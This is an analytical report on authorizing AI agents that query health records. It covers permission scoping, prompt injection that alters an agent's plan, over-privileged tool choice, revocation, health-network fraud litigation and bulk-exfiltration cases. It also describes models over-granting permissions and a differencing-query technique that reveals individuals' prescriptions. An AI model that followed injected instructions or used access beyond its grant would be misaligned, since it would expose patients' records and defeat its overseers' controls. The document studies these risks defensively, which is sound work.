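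Most of the commercial models' errors were over-grants. For requests that spanned several applications, the permissions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose allowed 1.47 times as many operations as the solver's, and GPT-5's allowed 1.12 times as many. These models rarely under-granted, except in multi-step Outlook tasks, where one permission's name wrongly suggests that it includes another. Product teams over-grant too. Zhu and colleagues found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised as read-only, but the permissions it requested also allowed it to change and delete email.

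Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones do better on at least part of the job. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, gave six frontier models lists of possible grants. In 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, they picked a grant that contained no smaller grant sufficient for the task. However, choosing from a list is easier than composing a grant from scratch. Also, in 22.1% of the decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk.

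Xu also found that a task may have no single smallest sufficient grant. Xu generated tasks from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. About 30% of the tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office and administration services, had at least two minimal grants, neither of which contained the other, compared with 3.2% of the Google tasks. One Google task, reading basic information about a data project, has two minimal grants. One covers 286 operations, some of which change data, and the other covers 565 but is read-only. Someone has to decide which grant is riskier, as a hospital would if it had to choose between a grant to read a whole chart and a grant to read and edit one section of it.

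A harder problem is that MiniScope's solver depends on the agent's plan. If an injected instruction has already altered the plan, the solver will find the smallest permissions for the altered version, and the user's approval is the only remaining safeguard. That safeguard is weak if people approve nearly everything. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation of three months of Gmail use, between 18% and 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on the user's habits.

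Software could instead fix the limit before the agent reads anything. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) does this for coding agents. A model predicts a limit on authority for the whole task before it can see the code or any tool output, and sub-agents can receive authority only within that limit. Text injected into the code or tool output therefore cannot raise the limit. But the prediction may leave out something the agent later needs, such as the scan at the third hospital.

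*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent's permissions change during a task. A model drafts a policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. A separate program then checks whether each update narrows or widens the policy. Updates that narrow it take effect automatically, but those that widen it need approval. On AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, this cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little loss in tasks completed. Only 6% of updates widened the policy.

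Shi and colleagues got the 1.0% figure by automatically approving every widening of the agent's scope, to imitate a careless user. Refusing every widening gave the lowest attack rate of the automatic settings, and human review brought the rate to zero. A policy fixed at the start allowed more attacks and completed fewer tasks than automatic approval, probably because it could not narrow as the agent learned details such as the right recipient. These results are the best evidence that software can adjust a scope during a task without giving the attacker control of it.

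This may not carry over to health records. In the AgentDojo tests, the researchers allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools throughout so that agents could gather information, but in a hospital, reading is itself sensitive. A policy that is too narrow also does more harm there, because an agent that cannot see the medication list may draft a referral that omits a dangerous allergy. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that researchers measure false refusals and the burden on users as well as attacks. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a system that translates a request into permissions for specific operations, and reports that it blocked every attack in its tests while allowing every legitimate task. *Authorization Architectures* warns that this translation can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt could request too broad a scope.

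Scope matters more because many agents don't reliably choose the least powerful tool that works. In the 544 simulated scenarios of *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), 6 of 11 models chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time, according to Parkinson and colleagues. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that labelling tools with their level of privilege reduced the problem in every model where it occurred at a measurable rate.

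Zhou and Zhang conclude more broadly that least privilege should begin with the choice of plan. Before asking for more permissions, the agent should look for a plan that achieves its goal well enough with the permissions it already has.

Parkinson and colleagues would encourage this with prices. Their agent has a small baseline of access and borrows more for limited periods, from a budget that refills over time. Borrowing gets more expensive as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside world. The price is multiplied by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of the combination already present. The multiplier is therefore 1.5 when the agent has one of the three elements and 3 when it has two, and the system refuses the third outright.

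The scheme is still untested, but the combination rule alone would be awkward for the referral agent. The agent reads records from other hospitals, which contain text the clinic did not write, handles a sensitive chart, and sends a letter outside the clinic. The rule would require a person to send the letter, because any sub-agent would inherit the session's history.

### Cancelling a permission during a task

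The physician may cancel the referral after the lookup agent has received its token. The clinic's server can invalidate the token if it issued it, but may have no record of a token that the referral agent narrowed by itself. South calls revocation "largely unsolved" for chains of this kind and suggests capping the number of times a token works, to limit the damage when a cancellation comes late. A five-minute lifetime has a similar effect.

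Cancellation must also apply to queued work. Shajari describes a trading agent whose order is queued under "epoch 41", a version number for the agent's current authority. Before the order goes out, market conditions change, the agent's trading limit shrinks, and the number advances to 42. A program that checks the number just before sending rejects the order, whereas one that relies on the earlier approval sends it. The clinic could apply the same check to queued referral letters.

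Zhou and Zhang explain that revocation can block future reads but cannot retrieve information that has already reached a recipient. A request that another service has already accepted may still go ahead unless that service helps to stop it.

Overlapping grants cause a subtler problem. Suppose the lookup agent has permission through the referral agent, and the physician then withdraws the referral agent's authority. The lookup should stop unless the physician also authorised the lookup agent directly. Before the withdrawal, the lookup agent can read the same reports in either case, so the two cases look identical. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove in *ResidualAuth* that with N people and agents below the organisation, at least 2^(N(N−1)/2) situations (1,024 for N = 5) can look the same now but require different decisions after some later change.

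Storing the difference takes only ten bits in that case, so systems should keep a record of who granted what to whom. Choi and colleagues also found that models shouldn't interpret this record themselves. They gave four open models short extracts of the history for 16 pairs of cases that looked alike but needed opposite decisions. The models got both answers right in at most 2 pairs. When trusted software also supplied the current decision, they got 15 or 16 pairs right.

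### Whether the Arizona hospital would honour an Ohio token

Inside the clinic, one server can issue the tokens and one gateway can check them. South concludes that existing OAuth methods work well for agents in this setting but may fall short when agents work across organisations. An earlier proposal, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), would extend the login standards that websites already use, which should make adoption easier. But the organisations would still have to agree on whose tokens to accept and how to interpret the tokens' restrictions.

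They don't yet have a common way to write those restrictions down. *AI Identity* reports that NIST's agent identity project and industry guidance both treat the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as a blocking gap. Checking a macaroon also requires the issuer's secret key, so the Arizona hospital would need a copy of Ohio's key or would have to consult Ohio about each request. Biscuit, a newer format, avoids this by using public-key signatures, which anyone can check.

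This kind of network has a particular problem with patient identity. The restriction "patient = 4417" uses Ohio's number, but Arizona has its own number for the same person, which Ohio learns only after the matching query. Somebody would then have to issue a second token for the Arizona record. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) deals with the general form of this problem, in which a permitted request returns something the original permissions did not cover, as normally happens in a health exchange lookup.

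The requester fields that TEFCA requires identify the user and the clinic, but none of them can express a limit such as "imaging reports only". If Ohio's token reached the network as an ordinary treatment query, the restriction would disappear, just as Alice's name did from the mail credential.

Ohio could still get much of the benefit alone. Its gateway could compare every outgoing query with the token and discard any document outside the scope before it reached the agent. That would protect Arizona's patients from a hijacked agent at a clinic with such a gateway, but not from a clinic without one, and Arizona couldn't tell which clinics had one.

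## The view that the network's trust in the asker is the weak point

The Arizona hospital also cannot tell whether an organisation requesting a chart is treating the patient. The requester states its own purpose, and the responder acts on that statement. Some of the people who run and study these networks think this is the bigger problem. If they are right, better accounts and narrower tokens would not strengthen the weakest control.

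The rule for releasing a record shows why. For a query q, let s(q) be the purpose the requester states and a(q) the purpose it actually has. In outline, a responder with a duty to answer must release the record if

(the requester's directory entry lists treatment) ∧ (s(q) = treatment) ∧ (the patient matches) ∧ (no exception applies).

The actual purpose a(q) is not in the rule. A cardiologist and a data broker who both state treatment therefore get the same answer.

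The broker could adopt every control that identity specialists and security researchers recommend, giving its agent its own account, a named owner, complete logs and a token that covers one patient for five minutes. Even if each control worked, the chart would still go to the broker's customers. Arizona's controls over its own staff would not help either, because none of its staff opened the chart.

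Automation lets a requester take more records through a single directory entry. If the requester fetches r records a day and somebody removes it from the directory after T days, the loss is r × T. A clerk who needs five minutes per record would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve working years, to collect 300,000 records. A program with the same entry that fetches one record a second would take three and a half days.

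### Who vouches for whom

The law firm King & Spalding explains in *Navigating Recent Developments in the Health Information Technology Sector* that Carequality's Implementers and TEFCA's QHINs are responsible for ensuring that their members' requests meet the framework's standards, including having a medical purpose.

They also decide who can join. Brendan Keeler, an analyst at the consultancy HTD Health, sits on Carequality's steering committee. He wrote in *Epic v. Health Gorilla* that once a participant is in the directory, the others must release records in response to its treatment queries. TEFCA's duty to respond has exceptions, but a hospital can hardly invoke one when it cannot tell that a query's stated purpose is false.

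Mosaic Health System, one of the responders, told patients in its *Website Substitute Notice* that it does not manually review treatment requests and that there is "no programmatic way" to determine whether a requester used the records for treatment. Mosaic considers implementers responsible for ensuring that each request really is for treatment.

Health Gorilla, an implementer that connected several of the companies Mosaic named, describes its own role more narrowly. In a statement about one of those customers, it said that it provides the infrastructure, does not review patient information, and relied in good faith on what the customer told it. The hospital therefore relied on an implementer that was itself relying on the customer. Neither account describes anyone comparing a request with evidence that the patient was receiving care.

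### The lawsuit over 300,000 records

Mosaic published its notice because of a dispute that is now in court. Epic sells record software to hospitals and competes with Health Gorilla as an implementer. In January 2026 it sued Health Gorilla and a group of that company's customers in a federal court in California. Its co-plaintiffs are OCHIN, a health IT provider, and three health systems: Reid Health, Trinity Health and UMass Memorial Health.

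According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's lawsuit against Health Gorilla raises broader issues*, the plaintiffs allege that the customers improperly obtained nearly 300,000 records from organisations that use Epic, and an unknown number from elsewhere, including the Department of Veterans Affairs. They allege that the customers said the records were for treatment and then marketed them to lawyers looking for people to join mass injury lawsuits.

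In the complaint, Epic alleges that the companies passed for clinics by using fictitious websites, shell companies and sham provider numbers, and by putting meaningless documents into patients' charts to give the impression of treatment. King & Spalding notes a further allegation that they manipulated metrics to make their access patterns look more like a normal provider's. Epic also alleges that the people involved started new companies when a network caught the old ones. In one example from the complaint, reported by Healthcare Dive, a firm called Integritort lost its access in the same month that Mammoth, which Integritort's former chief executive had co-founded, began fetching records through Health Gorilla.

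Health Gorilla denies wrongdoing. Epic had raised concerns about four companies about three months before it sued, and Health Gorilla says it suspended the companies Epic identified on the same day. Health Gorilla (2026) later accused Epic of using litigation "as a weapon". In February, it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Epic should first have used the frameworks' own dispute procedures. It also argued that fraud requires actual knowledge and that the complaint shows negligence at most, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health Gorilla urges court to toss lawsuit filed by Epic, health systems*. Epic replied that a lack of knowledge was no excuse, because Health Gorilla had a responsibility to safeguard the data.

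That legal argument matters for the network's design because, if Health Gorilla did not know, a customer's false statement was enough to release the records even though every other party acted in good faith.

On 13 March one defendant, GuardDog Telehealth, agreed to a judgment against it. Epic's *Defendant GuardDog Telehealth Admits to Providing Patient Records to Law Firms* (2026) quotes the filing, in which GuardDog admitted that it had intended to provide chronic care management and remote monitoring, but that this "did not happen". Instead, throughout its existence, its business was to request, review and summarise medical records and supply them to law firms. It obtained the records through Carequality by stating that its purpose was treatment.

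The agreed order permanently bars GuardDog from requesting records through either framework and gives it a week to delete those it obtained. GuardDog also admitted that its predecessor company had done the same since 2022, according to Fierce Healthcare's *GuardDog Telehealth, Epic reach agreement in ongoing fraud lawsuit over health records*. That is more than three years before the lawsuit, so T in the formula above was very long. GuardDog paid no money under the judgment, and the claims against the other defendants remain, as Healthcare Innovation reported in *In Stipulated Judgment, GuardDog Telehealth Admits Providing Patient Records to Law Firms* (2026).

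Health Gorilla responded by releasing a marketing case study that the two companies had prepared in 2025. It also described 21 recorded meetings between July 2024 and November 2025 in which, it said, GuardDog consistently explained how its clinicians would review records, plan treatment and monitor patients. In the same statement, GuardDog's co-owner, Justine Hanna, maintained that the purpose had always been treatment, "including when GuardDog sent records to law firms", and that the patients had signed HIPAA authorisations.

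Hanna's position is hard to reconcile with the admission that the planned care never happened. A patient's signature can make it lawful to send a chart to a lawyer, but it does not turn the request into one for treatment. If the recordings are as Health Gorilla describes them, they support its claim that GuardDog misled it. They also show that this kind of check is weak, since the people who gave the same description in 21 meetings had a reason to give it.

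GuardDog's case suggests that vetting at entry may not solve the problem. The company says it started with a plan to treat patients, so an examiner who interviewed its founders could have correctly believed that they intended to. TEFCA's vetting rules of July 2026 include checks of a provider's name, addresses, national number and type, and a request for evidence that HIPAA applies to it. These checks should make sham provider numbers harder to use, but they would not reveal that a properly registered company had stopped, or never started, seeing patients.

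In June Epic dropped its claims against another defendant, SelfRx, a company that manages chronic conditions. Epic had accused it of retrieving more than 100,000 records for financial gain, but SelfRx now said it did not know who had taken them (Olsen, 2026, *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit*). According to Epic's *Abuse on the Interoperability Networks*, somebody used SelfRx's Carequality directory entry to take the records. SelfRx's founder swore in a declaration that the company had "requested medical records for only 21 patients".

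Even a hundred records for each of those 21 patients would account for only 2,100. If both statements are true, some other party made nearly all the requests in SelfRx's name, and the hospitals answered them. The network identifies the asker by a directory entry, but here that entry belonged to a company that denies having asked. A user name inside the message would not prove who asked, because the sender fills in that field too.

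The courts have decided very little so far. The Sequoia Project's case page, *Epic Systems Corporation v. Health Gorilla*, lists the suit as pending, and the only outcomes it reports are the injunction against GuardDog and the dismissal of SelfRx. GuardDog agreed to the injunction without a trial.

Patients have since brought their own class actions. On 7 August the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, in its *Transfer Order* (2026), sent nine of them to one judge in Florida and said it intends to add Epic's suit. The panel wrote that Health Gorilla's conduct "led to all the alleged breaches", but this is not a finding of fault, because the panel's task was to choose a court. It listed as open questions whether and when Health Gorilla knew of its customers' intentions, whether the customers acquired records for impermissible purposes, and who received those records.

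The patients' cases also mean that a hospital that must answer treatment queries, but cannot test their stated purpose, may now have to defend its answers in court. Trinity Health and Reid Health are suing over the false requests, while patients are suing both of them for answering. Some patients are also suing Epic, arguing that the design of its exchange network is deficient.

### Where AI agents come in

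Neither the published accounts of Epic's complaint nor the panel's summary includes an allegation that an AI agent made the queries. TechTarget gives one defendant's name as "LlamaLab AI", and Keeler quotes a passage about that company's "director of patient records and automation", but neither detail shows what kind of software sent the requests. Staff could hardly have fetched 100,000 records by hand through one small company's entry, so some automation seems likely, but an ordinary script would have been enough.

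The case is therefore evidence about the network, not direct evidence about how agents behave. It still matters for agents because an agent would inherit whatever access its operator's directory entry provides. An operator that lies about its purpose can misuse that access through an agent that follows instructions perfectly, without prompt injection or a stolen password.

Agents could also make a false clinic cheaper to run. If Epic's allegations are right, the defendants needed websites, plausible documents and believable access patterns. A language model can write a convincing visit note for each patient at almost no cost, and an agent can spread its requests over the day as a busy practice would. Tests that look for returned documents or regular office hours would be less useful for detecting false clinics. This is a forecast based on what the defendants allegedly faked, and the lawsuit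 itself doesn't show it.

Honest organisations have a related problem, which Keeler calls secondary use. A company may treat patients in one part of its business and do research, marketing or legal work in another. It truthfully requests a chart from a hospital for treatment, and another department later uses the chart for its own work. When staff do this, somebody has to ask for the chart or look it up, but an agent that works for several departments may already hold it. The hospital has no way to learn that the purpose has changed.

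### Finding one false claim in four thousand

Exchange through TEFCA grew from about 10 million records in January 2025 to more than one billion by 26 June 2026, when HHS, the US health department, announced the total. HHS said this growth took "less than one year", but it took about seventeen months. If the 464 million documents that Barber and colleagues reported for 2025 are counted in the same unit, more than half of the billion came in the first half of 2026.

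Carequality handles 1.2 billion exchanges a month, about as many as, or more than, TEFCA's total to that date. Spending one minute reviewing each exchange would take 20 million hours a month, which is full-time work for about 125,000 people.

Random checks of individual queries would not do much better. Health Gorilla put the disputed activity at under 0.03% of exchange volume. That fits the complaint, since 300,000 records are 0.025% of one month of Carequality traffic, or one in 4,000. The true share must be smaller if the requests took place over several years. But suppose it were one in 4,000. The chance that a random sample of n exchanges contains at least one false one is

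1 − (1 − 1/4,000)ⁿ,

which is 22% for a sample of 1,000. Reaching 95% would take about 12,000 exchanges, and a reviewer would have to recognise the false one by looking at it.

Sampling by organisation makes more sense. If nearly all of a company's requests are false, as GuardDog's admission implies its own were, an auditor who picks ten patients and asks for proof of their care should find the problem in an afternoon. Health Gorilla cited the low percentage as evidence that the network works well. The low percentage is also why the network took so long to notice the problem, and it is a poor measure of harm to the people whose records went to law firms.

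Statistics can help choose which organisations to audit. Mosaic reported that anomalies in exchange trends, along with complaints from other customers, made Epic suspicious. Sixty-three health care providers have signed a letter asking for stricter vetting and this kind of anomaly detection. A simple version might compare the number of patients a company asks about with the number of clinicians it employs, or flag a telehealth start-up whose requests begin to resemble those of a records-retrieval service. The allegation about manipulated metrics suggests that dishonest companies will study whatever the monitors measure.

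The federal government has also begun to look at organisations. In its June announcement, HHS reported that ONC had awarded a new contract to strengthen oversight of TEFCA and verify that participants follow its policies. ONC is reviewing QHINs and their participants, and plans to refer possible fraud and information blocking to enforcement agencies, including the Department of Justice. GuardDog would probably have passed a review of written policies alone, and HHS did not say whether the reviewers will ask for proof that patients received care, or how many participants they will examine.

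Carequality funded a review of every existing directory entry for treatment and presented the findings in June 2025. In January 2026 it introduced a faster dispute process, with outside experts for complex issues such as disagreements over what counts as treatment. It has also proposed to show more clearly when a member is suspended, terminated or out of compliance, which might make it harder for that member to leave one implementer and join through another.

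But Carequality also paused work on its own definition of treatment until TEFCA had made more progress. This gap is serious because Hanna's defence of GuardDog depends on a very broad reading of "treatment", and an auditor without an agreed definition will find it hard to reject such a reading in less blatant cases.

### Naming the organisation behind a query

The dispute over SelfRx's entry is about who was asking, and both frameworks' rules on delegates are meant to make that traceable. The technical side of Carequality's delegation policy went into production in October 2025, and since 1 February 2026 the policy has prohibited delegated queries without an approved notice. That month, Carequality's staff were still writing guidance to help companies work out which role they play.

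Under these rules, an outside company whose AI agent gathers records for a clinic should appear in the network as the clinic's delegate. A responder could then see that the query came through, say, a referral-software supplier. It could also notice if that supplier suddenly asked about ten times as many patients as usual across all its clients, which the clinic's name alone would not reveal.

The policy works only on companies that declare themselves delegates. Someone who queries as SelfRx, rather than as its delegate, gives the network nothing to compare with a notice. Implementers could partly close this gap by tying each directory entry to credentials that only the named organisation and its approved delegates hold, and by asking the organisation to confirm its monthly totals. A company that believed it had asked about 21 patients would notice if its statement showed 100,000 records.

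### What stricter checks would cost

Health Gorilla replied that suspicion harms patients. Its chief executive, Bob Watson, said that patients become "collateral damage" when organisations stop answering treatment queries. The company reported that some had restricted or paused their responses after Epic's lawsuit became public, but it gave no figures for how many did so or how much care they delayed. Still, a doctor who cannot see an earlier scan may repeat it, and one who cannot see a recorded allergy may prescribe the wrong drug.

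False alarms would be the main drawback of automated monitoring. Carequality connects about 50,000 clinics. Suppose that 50 of them were false, and that a detector caught 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the genuine ones. It would flag 45 false clinics and about 500 real ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be mistakes. Immediately suspending every flagged clinic would therefore cut off hundreds of real practices. A short audit while exchange continued would disrupt them much less, but a program fetching a record a second could take 86,400 in the first day. A temporary cap on volume for flagged organisations looks like a sensible compromise, since it limits r while the auditors work to reduce T.

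The other part of the reply is about competition. The established companies have the most influence over which newcomers count as legitimate, and they may lose customers to those newcomers. Particle Health, a smaller data company, accuses Epic, an implementer with a dominant record system, of using access to records to keep rivals out. In September 2025, a federal judge allowed Particle's core monopolisation claims to proceed, as Fierce Healthcare reported in *Particle Health's antitrust lawsuit against Epic moves forward*. Texas's attorney general sued Epic in December over similar concerns.

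Those claims are also unproven, and the record in Particle's case is mixed. In *Epic to face key antitrust claims in ongoing lawsuit*, Epic told the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review that the same ruling had called a corrective plan Carequality imposed on Particle "entirely reasonable". Integritort, whose former chief executive co-founded Mammoth, was a Particle customer. A company can have a commercial motive for a complaint that turns out to be correct, and GuardDog's admission is the best example so far.

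The conflict of interest extends to the bodies that make the rules. Carequality's steering committee has 18 voting members, including employees of Epic, Trinity Health and Particle Health. A Health Gorilla employee sits on its advisory council. Implementers nominate people for the panels that decide disputes, and the steering committee selects the panels from those nominees. One argument for this arrangement is that these people understand the network, but a small company facing suspension might reasonably doubt that they are neutral. Federal reviewers have no competing product to protect. Watson has called for a stronger and more neutral federal role, so the main defendant and the government seem to largely agree on this point.

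Uncertainty about the rules could do damage even without a suspension. Keeler warned that a broad court ruling on the meaning of treatment, or strict liability for later misuse, could increase the legal risk for companies that combine telehealth with record retrieval, including some that do treat patients. A large health system can afford lawyers to interpret the rules, but a start-up whose agent gathers records before each video appointment may leave the network.

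Don Rucker, a former national coordinator for health IT who now works for the data company 1upHealth, would rely less on stated purposes. In an interview with Fierce Healthcare, he proposed that nobody should get the data without a signed business agreement and permission from the patient, the payer or the provider. The responder could check this permission, whereas it has to take a stated purpose on trust. Requiring permission would also slow down the ordinary cases the networks exist for, such as treating a new patient who is too ill to sign anything. GuardDog's requests might still have qualified if its patients signed the authorisations that Hanna describes, but the hospitals would have known they were sending the charts to lawyers.

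## Whether roles limit harm when queries are automated

Vetting can keep a fake clinic off the network, but it doesn't stop a real clinic's agent from opening too many charts. Under the managed-accounts view, the agent's role should limit the damage, but the role check doesn't factor in earlier requests.

Suppose a nurse's role covers the charts of 8,000 patients, and the nurse opens 60 in a shift. At that rate, opening all 8,000 would take about 133 shifts, or six months of full-time work. Software with the same role that opens one chart a second would take about two hours and thirteen minutes.

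The role still limits harm here, because neither the nurse nor the software can open a chart outside the 8,000 it covers. But a nurse would need months to work through all of those charts, while the software could finish in a morning, so the hospital has much less time to notice. The protection therefore depends on how few records the role covers. In a federated network, permission to "query outside records" covers anyone whose details the agent can supply and match, which could be most of the patients in the network.

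### What many permitted answers reveal together

Counting records can understate the harm because of aggregation, in which many permitted answers together reveal something that no single answer does.

Suppose 200 of a hospital's employees are also its patients. A reporting role allows queries for totals but not access to individual charts, and the database blocks totals for groups of fewer than ten. An agent with this role asks how many of the 200 take an antidepressant, and the answer is 31. It then asks about the same group without one porter, and the answer is 30, so the porter takes an antidepressant. The role permitted both queries, and both groups were far above the minimum size.

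A curious manager could do this by hand for a colleague or two. Software can repeat the second query, leaving out a different person each time, so 201 queries give the answer for all 200 employees. At one query a second, that takes less than three and a half minutes. An agent might do it without bad intent, for example if a manager asked which employees were likely to need sick leave.

The pieces can come from more than one database. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy research, extends the problem to an agent's whole task and to messages between agents. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) calls the problem the "mosaic effect" and gives the example of someone who posts a conference acceptance email with the name covered. A second post reveals the person's city, and the conference publishes its list of accepted papers. An agent that combines all three can narrow down who the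 person is.

A limit on the number of steps may do little to prevent such leaks, because one set of measurements suggests that most of them happen early. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), an adversary observed multi-agent systems for up to 20 turns. For leaks through the agents' behaviour, the average number of protected values disclosed per run rose from 0.02 after one turn to 0.32 after twenty. Of the 311 first-time disclosures, 188 came in the second and third turns and only 69 in the last ten, so a cut-off after ten turns would have prevented fewer than a quarter of them. The pattern may differ for database queries. In the antidepressant example, the first query reveals nothing about any individual, and each later one reveals one more person's prescription.

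### Records taken in bulk with working accounts

There is little direct evidence yet on how much data agents take when only a role limits them. The closest evidence is a handful of cases in which people took records in bulk through accounts that passed every check.

One of these involved a government network much like a health record exchange. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies came under pressure to share more information, and the State Department put many of its diplomatic cables into a database on SIPRNet, the military's network for secret material. Nearly half a million employees and contractors could read them, according to Warrick (2010, *WikiLeaks cable dump reveals flaws of State Department's information-sharing tool*).

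Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, was one of those readers. Alexa O'Brien's *Witness*, an account of the court testimony, notes that analysts in Manning's workplace were authorised to view the database and received a link that needed no password. Manning used Wget, a free program that downloads files automatically. Courthouse News reported from the trial that a forensic examiner found more than 149,000 connections to a military server in one day, or about 1.7 a second. The examiner told the judge that someone "really dedicated" might manage this without software.

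Manning took about 250,000 cables. In *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks* (2011), a Senate Homeland Security Committee hearing record, Senator Susan Collins complained that the government had apparently failed to detect more than 250,000 downloads in under two months. Thomas Ferguson, a Pentagon official, said that about 40% of the military's systems in the continental United States had a new security monitoring tool at the time, but systems in the war zone did not.

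The State Department could not have noticed either. Patrick Kennedy, its undersecretary for management, told the senators that the department shared cables with 65 agencies and left each agency to control which of its people saw them. Warrick reported that the department could not assign individual passwords or scrutinise the Pentagon's users. The Arizona hospital depends on the Ohio clinic in much the same way to control who sees shared data.

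Collins and the committee's chairman, Joseph Lieberman, both favoured role-based access as part of the remedy. It would have helped, because Manning could read cables about countries unrelated to the job. But even if Manning's role had covered only cables about Iraq, Manning could still have used Wget to copy all of those.

Manning's lawyers later argued that downloading the documents quickly did not change the nature of the access. The digital-rights group EFF supported them, arguing that breaking a written policy on software was not a computer crime. An army appeals court rejected the defence's arguments, according to the Courage Foundation's *Military court rejects Chelsea Manning’s appeal*. The US Supreme Court read the same computer-crime law more narrowly in another case in 2021, so the army court's ruling may be a poor guide now. The written rule against unauthorised software did not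 stop the downloads.

Edward Snowden was a systems administrator working for a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii, and his duties included transferring large numbers of files between servers. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), he began mass downloads on 12 July 2012 with Wget and a similar tool, both of which were available on the network for administrators' legitimate use. He sometimes wrote short scripts that collected numbered pages in order.

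Snowden eventually removed more than 1.5 million documents. The copying set off no alerts for abnormal traffic because large transfers were part of his work. A fellow administrator noticed how full his personal drive was, but Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties. His employer reported him on 5 June 2013, almost eleven months after the downloads began and on the day the first newspaper story appeared.

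Investigators thought the copying "should have been easily detected", according to The Durango Herald's *Snowden used low-cost tool to best NSA*. That criticism would be fair if an ordinary analyst had run the same software, but an alert based on volume works much less well for someone whose normal volume is already high. A narrower role might not have been enough either, because Snowden also persuaded colleagues to give him their credentials and used them to reach material his own account could not open. The committee did not interview Snowden or his co-workers, so its judgements of his character deserve some caution, but its technical account draws on the NSA's own documents.

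The two hospital cases involved much lower volumes. Memorial Healthcare System, which runs six hospitals in South Florida, gave staff at affiliated doctors' offices access to its records. From April 2011 to April 2012, somebody made daily use of a login belonging to a former employee of one of those offices, affecting 80,000 people. HHS's *$5.5 million HIPAA settlement shines light on the importance of audit controls* (2017) reports that Memorial had no working procedure for reviewing and ending users' access. It also failed to check its activity records regularly, although it had identified this problem in its own risk analyses from 2007 onwards.

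An assistant clerk at Montefiore Medical Center in New York needed access to patients' names, birth dates and Social Security numbers for work. According to the indictment, as ABC7 New York reported, the clerk printed records almost daily and sold them for as little as $3 each. SC Magazine's *Thousands of Montefiore patients notified of breach, eight suspects indicted* puts the number of patients affected at 12,517 between January and June 2013. Montefiore learned of the theft in May 2015, when police told the hospital about evidence concerning one patient. HHS (2024) found that the hospital had failed to analyse its risks properly or monitor activity in its systems, and Montefiore paid $4.75 million to settle.

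The averages are revealing, although they hide variation from day to day.

| Case | Records | Period of copying | Average per day | Time needed at one a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manning | 250,000 cables | Under two months | Over 4,000 | 2.9 days |
| Snowden | 1.5 million documents | About ten months | About 4,800 | 17 days |
| Memorial | 80,000 people | One year | 219 | 22 hours |
| Montefiore | 12,517 patients | Six months | 69 | 3.5 hours |

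The Montefiore clerk worked at about the same pace as the nurse who opens 60 charts a shift, so human speed is a weak safeguard if nobody looks at the logs. Still, Montefiore had six months to stop the theft, while software with the clerk's role could have finished in less than one shift.

Manning, Snowden and the clerk intended to take the records, and Snowden took trouble to avoid notice. An agent that misunderstands its task has no reason to hide, so its mistakes should be easier to spot. These cases are also well known partly because they were so large, and most employees who misuse records probably do it by hand, a few patients at a time. Agents normally automate their work, so a badly worded or injected instruction is enough to make one open 10,000 charts, even without a buyer or a grievance. If a hospital runs fifty copies of the agent, all of them may make the same mistake on the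 same day.

### Counting requests as well as checking them

The obvious remedy is to give the check a memory. Let n be the number of different patients whose charts the account has opened in some period, including the one it is now requesting. A cumulative control allows permission p to account a only if

p ∈ Perm(a) and n ≤ N,

where N is the limit. If the period is short and the count restarts, this is a rate limit. If N covers a whole task, it is a query budget.

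A limit of 200 charts a day would cut the one-a-second software's daily total from 86,400 to 200, but it would have had less effect in the hospital cases. An account could still open 73,000 charts in a year. If the limit had simply refused the extra requests, and the use of Memorial's stolen login had been fairly even, the number of people affected would have fallen by only about 9%. The Montefiore clerk might never have reached the limit. A rate limit only slows misuse, so a hospital also needs someone to investigate when an account keeps hitting it.

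Budgets of this kind predate AI agents. Parkinson and colleagues trace their scheme of prices and refilling budgets to a 2004 proposal for the US intelligence community, which priced access according to its risk. Later work combined budgets with RBAC. Parkinson and colleagues note that software, unlike people, can consider the price of every action without tiring of the decisions, but has no inherent reason to save its budget. Developers must give it one, and a separate program must enforce the ceiling in case that fails. In the long run, a refilling budget also behaves like a rate limit, so one that allows 50 charts a day allows 18,250 a year.

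Some older rules depend on which records a person has already seen. The best known is the Chinese Wall model, which David Brewer and Michael Nash published in 1989 with financial consultants in mind. It groups competing companies into conflict classes. A consultant may begin with any company, but after opening a file from Bank A, the consultant can no longer open one from Bank B. Bank A's other files remain available, and so do those of an oil company, which is in a different class. Formally, a consultant may read a file about company c only if they

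- have already read a file about c, or
- have read nothing about any company in c's conflict class.

A hospital could apply this to agents by treating all patients as members of one conflict class. Each session could then open only one patient's records. That would suit an agent that looks up imaging reports for a single referral, but an agent preparing referrals for fifty patients would need fifty sessions.

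A related rule could block the queries about antidepressants. The database would refuse a total if the group differed from an earlier group by fewer than ten people. It would need to check every account's queries against one shared history, because otherwise one account could ask about all 200 employees and another about the 199. Even then, the rule would only make the attack harder, because someone could sometimes work out an individual's answer by combining totals from several larger groups.

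RBAC's formal standard also includes a limited form of memory called dynamic separation of duty, which prevents a user from activating certain roles together in the same session. A clerk might hold both the role that requests payments and the one that approves them, but could not use both at once. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) argues that neither this rule nor the Chinese Wall covers an agent that combines different kinds of action across many tools and passes work to other agents.

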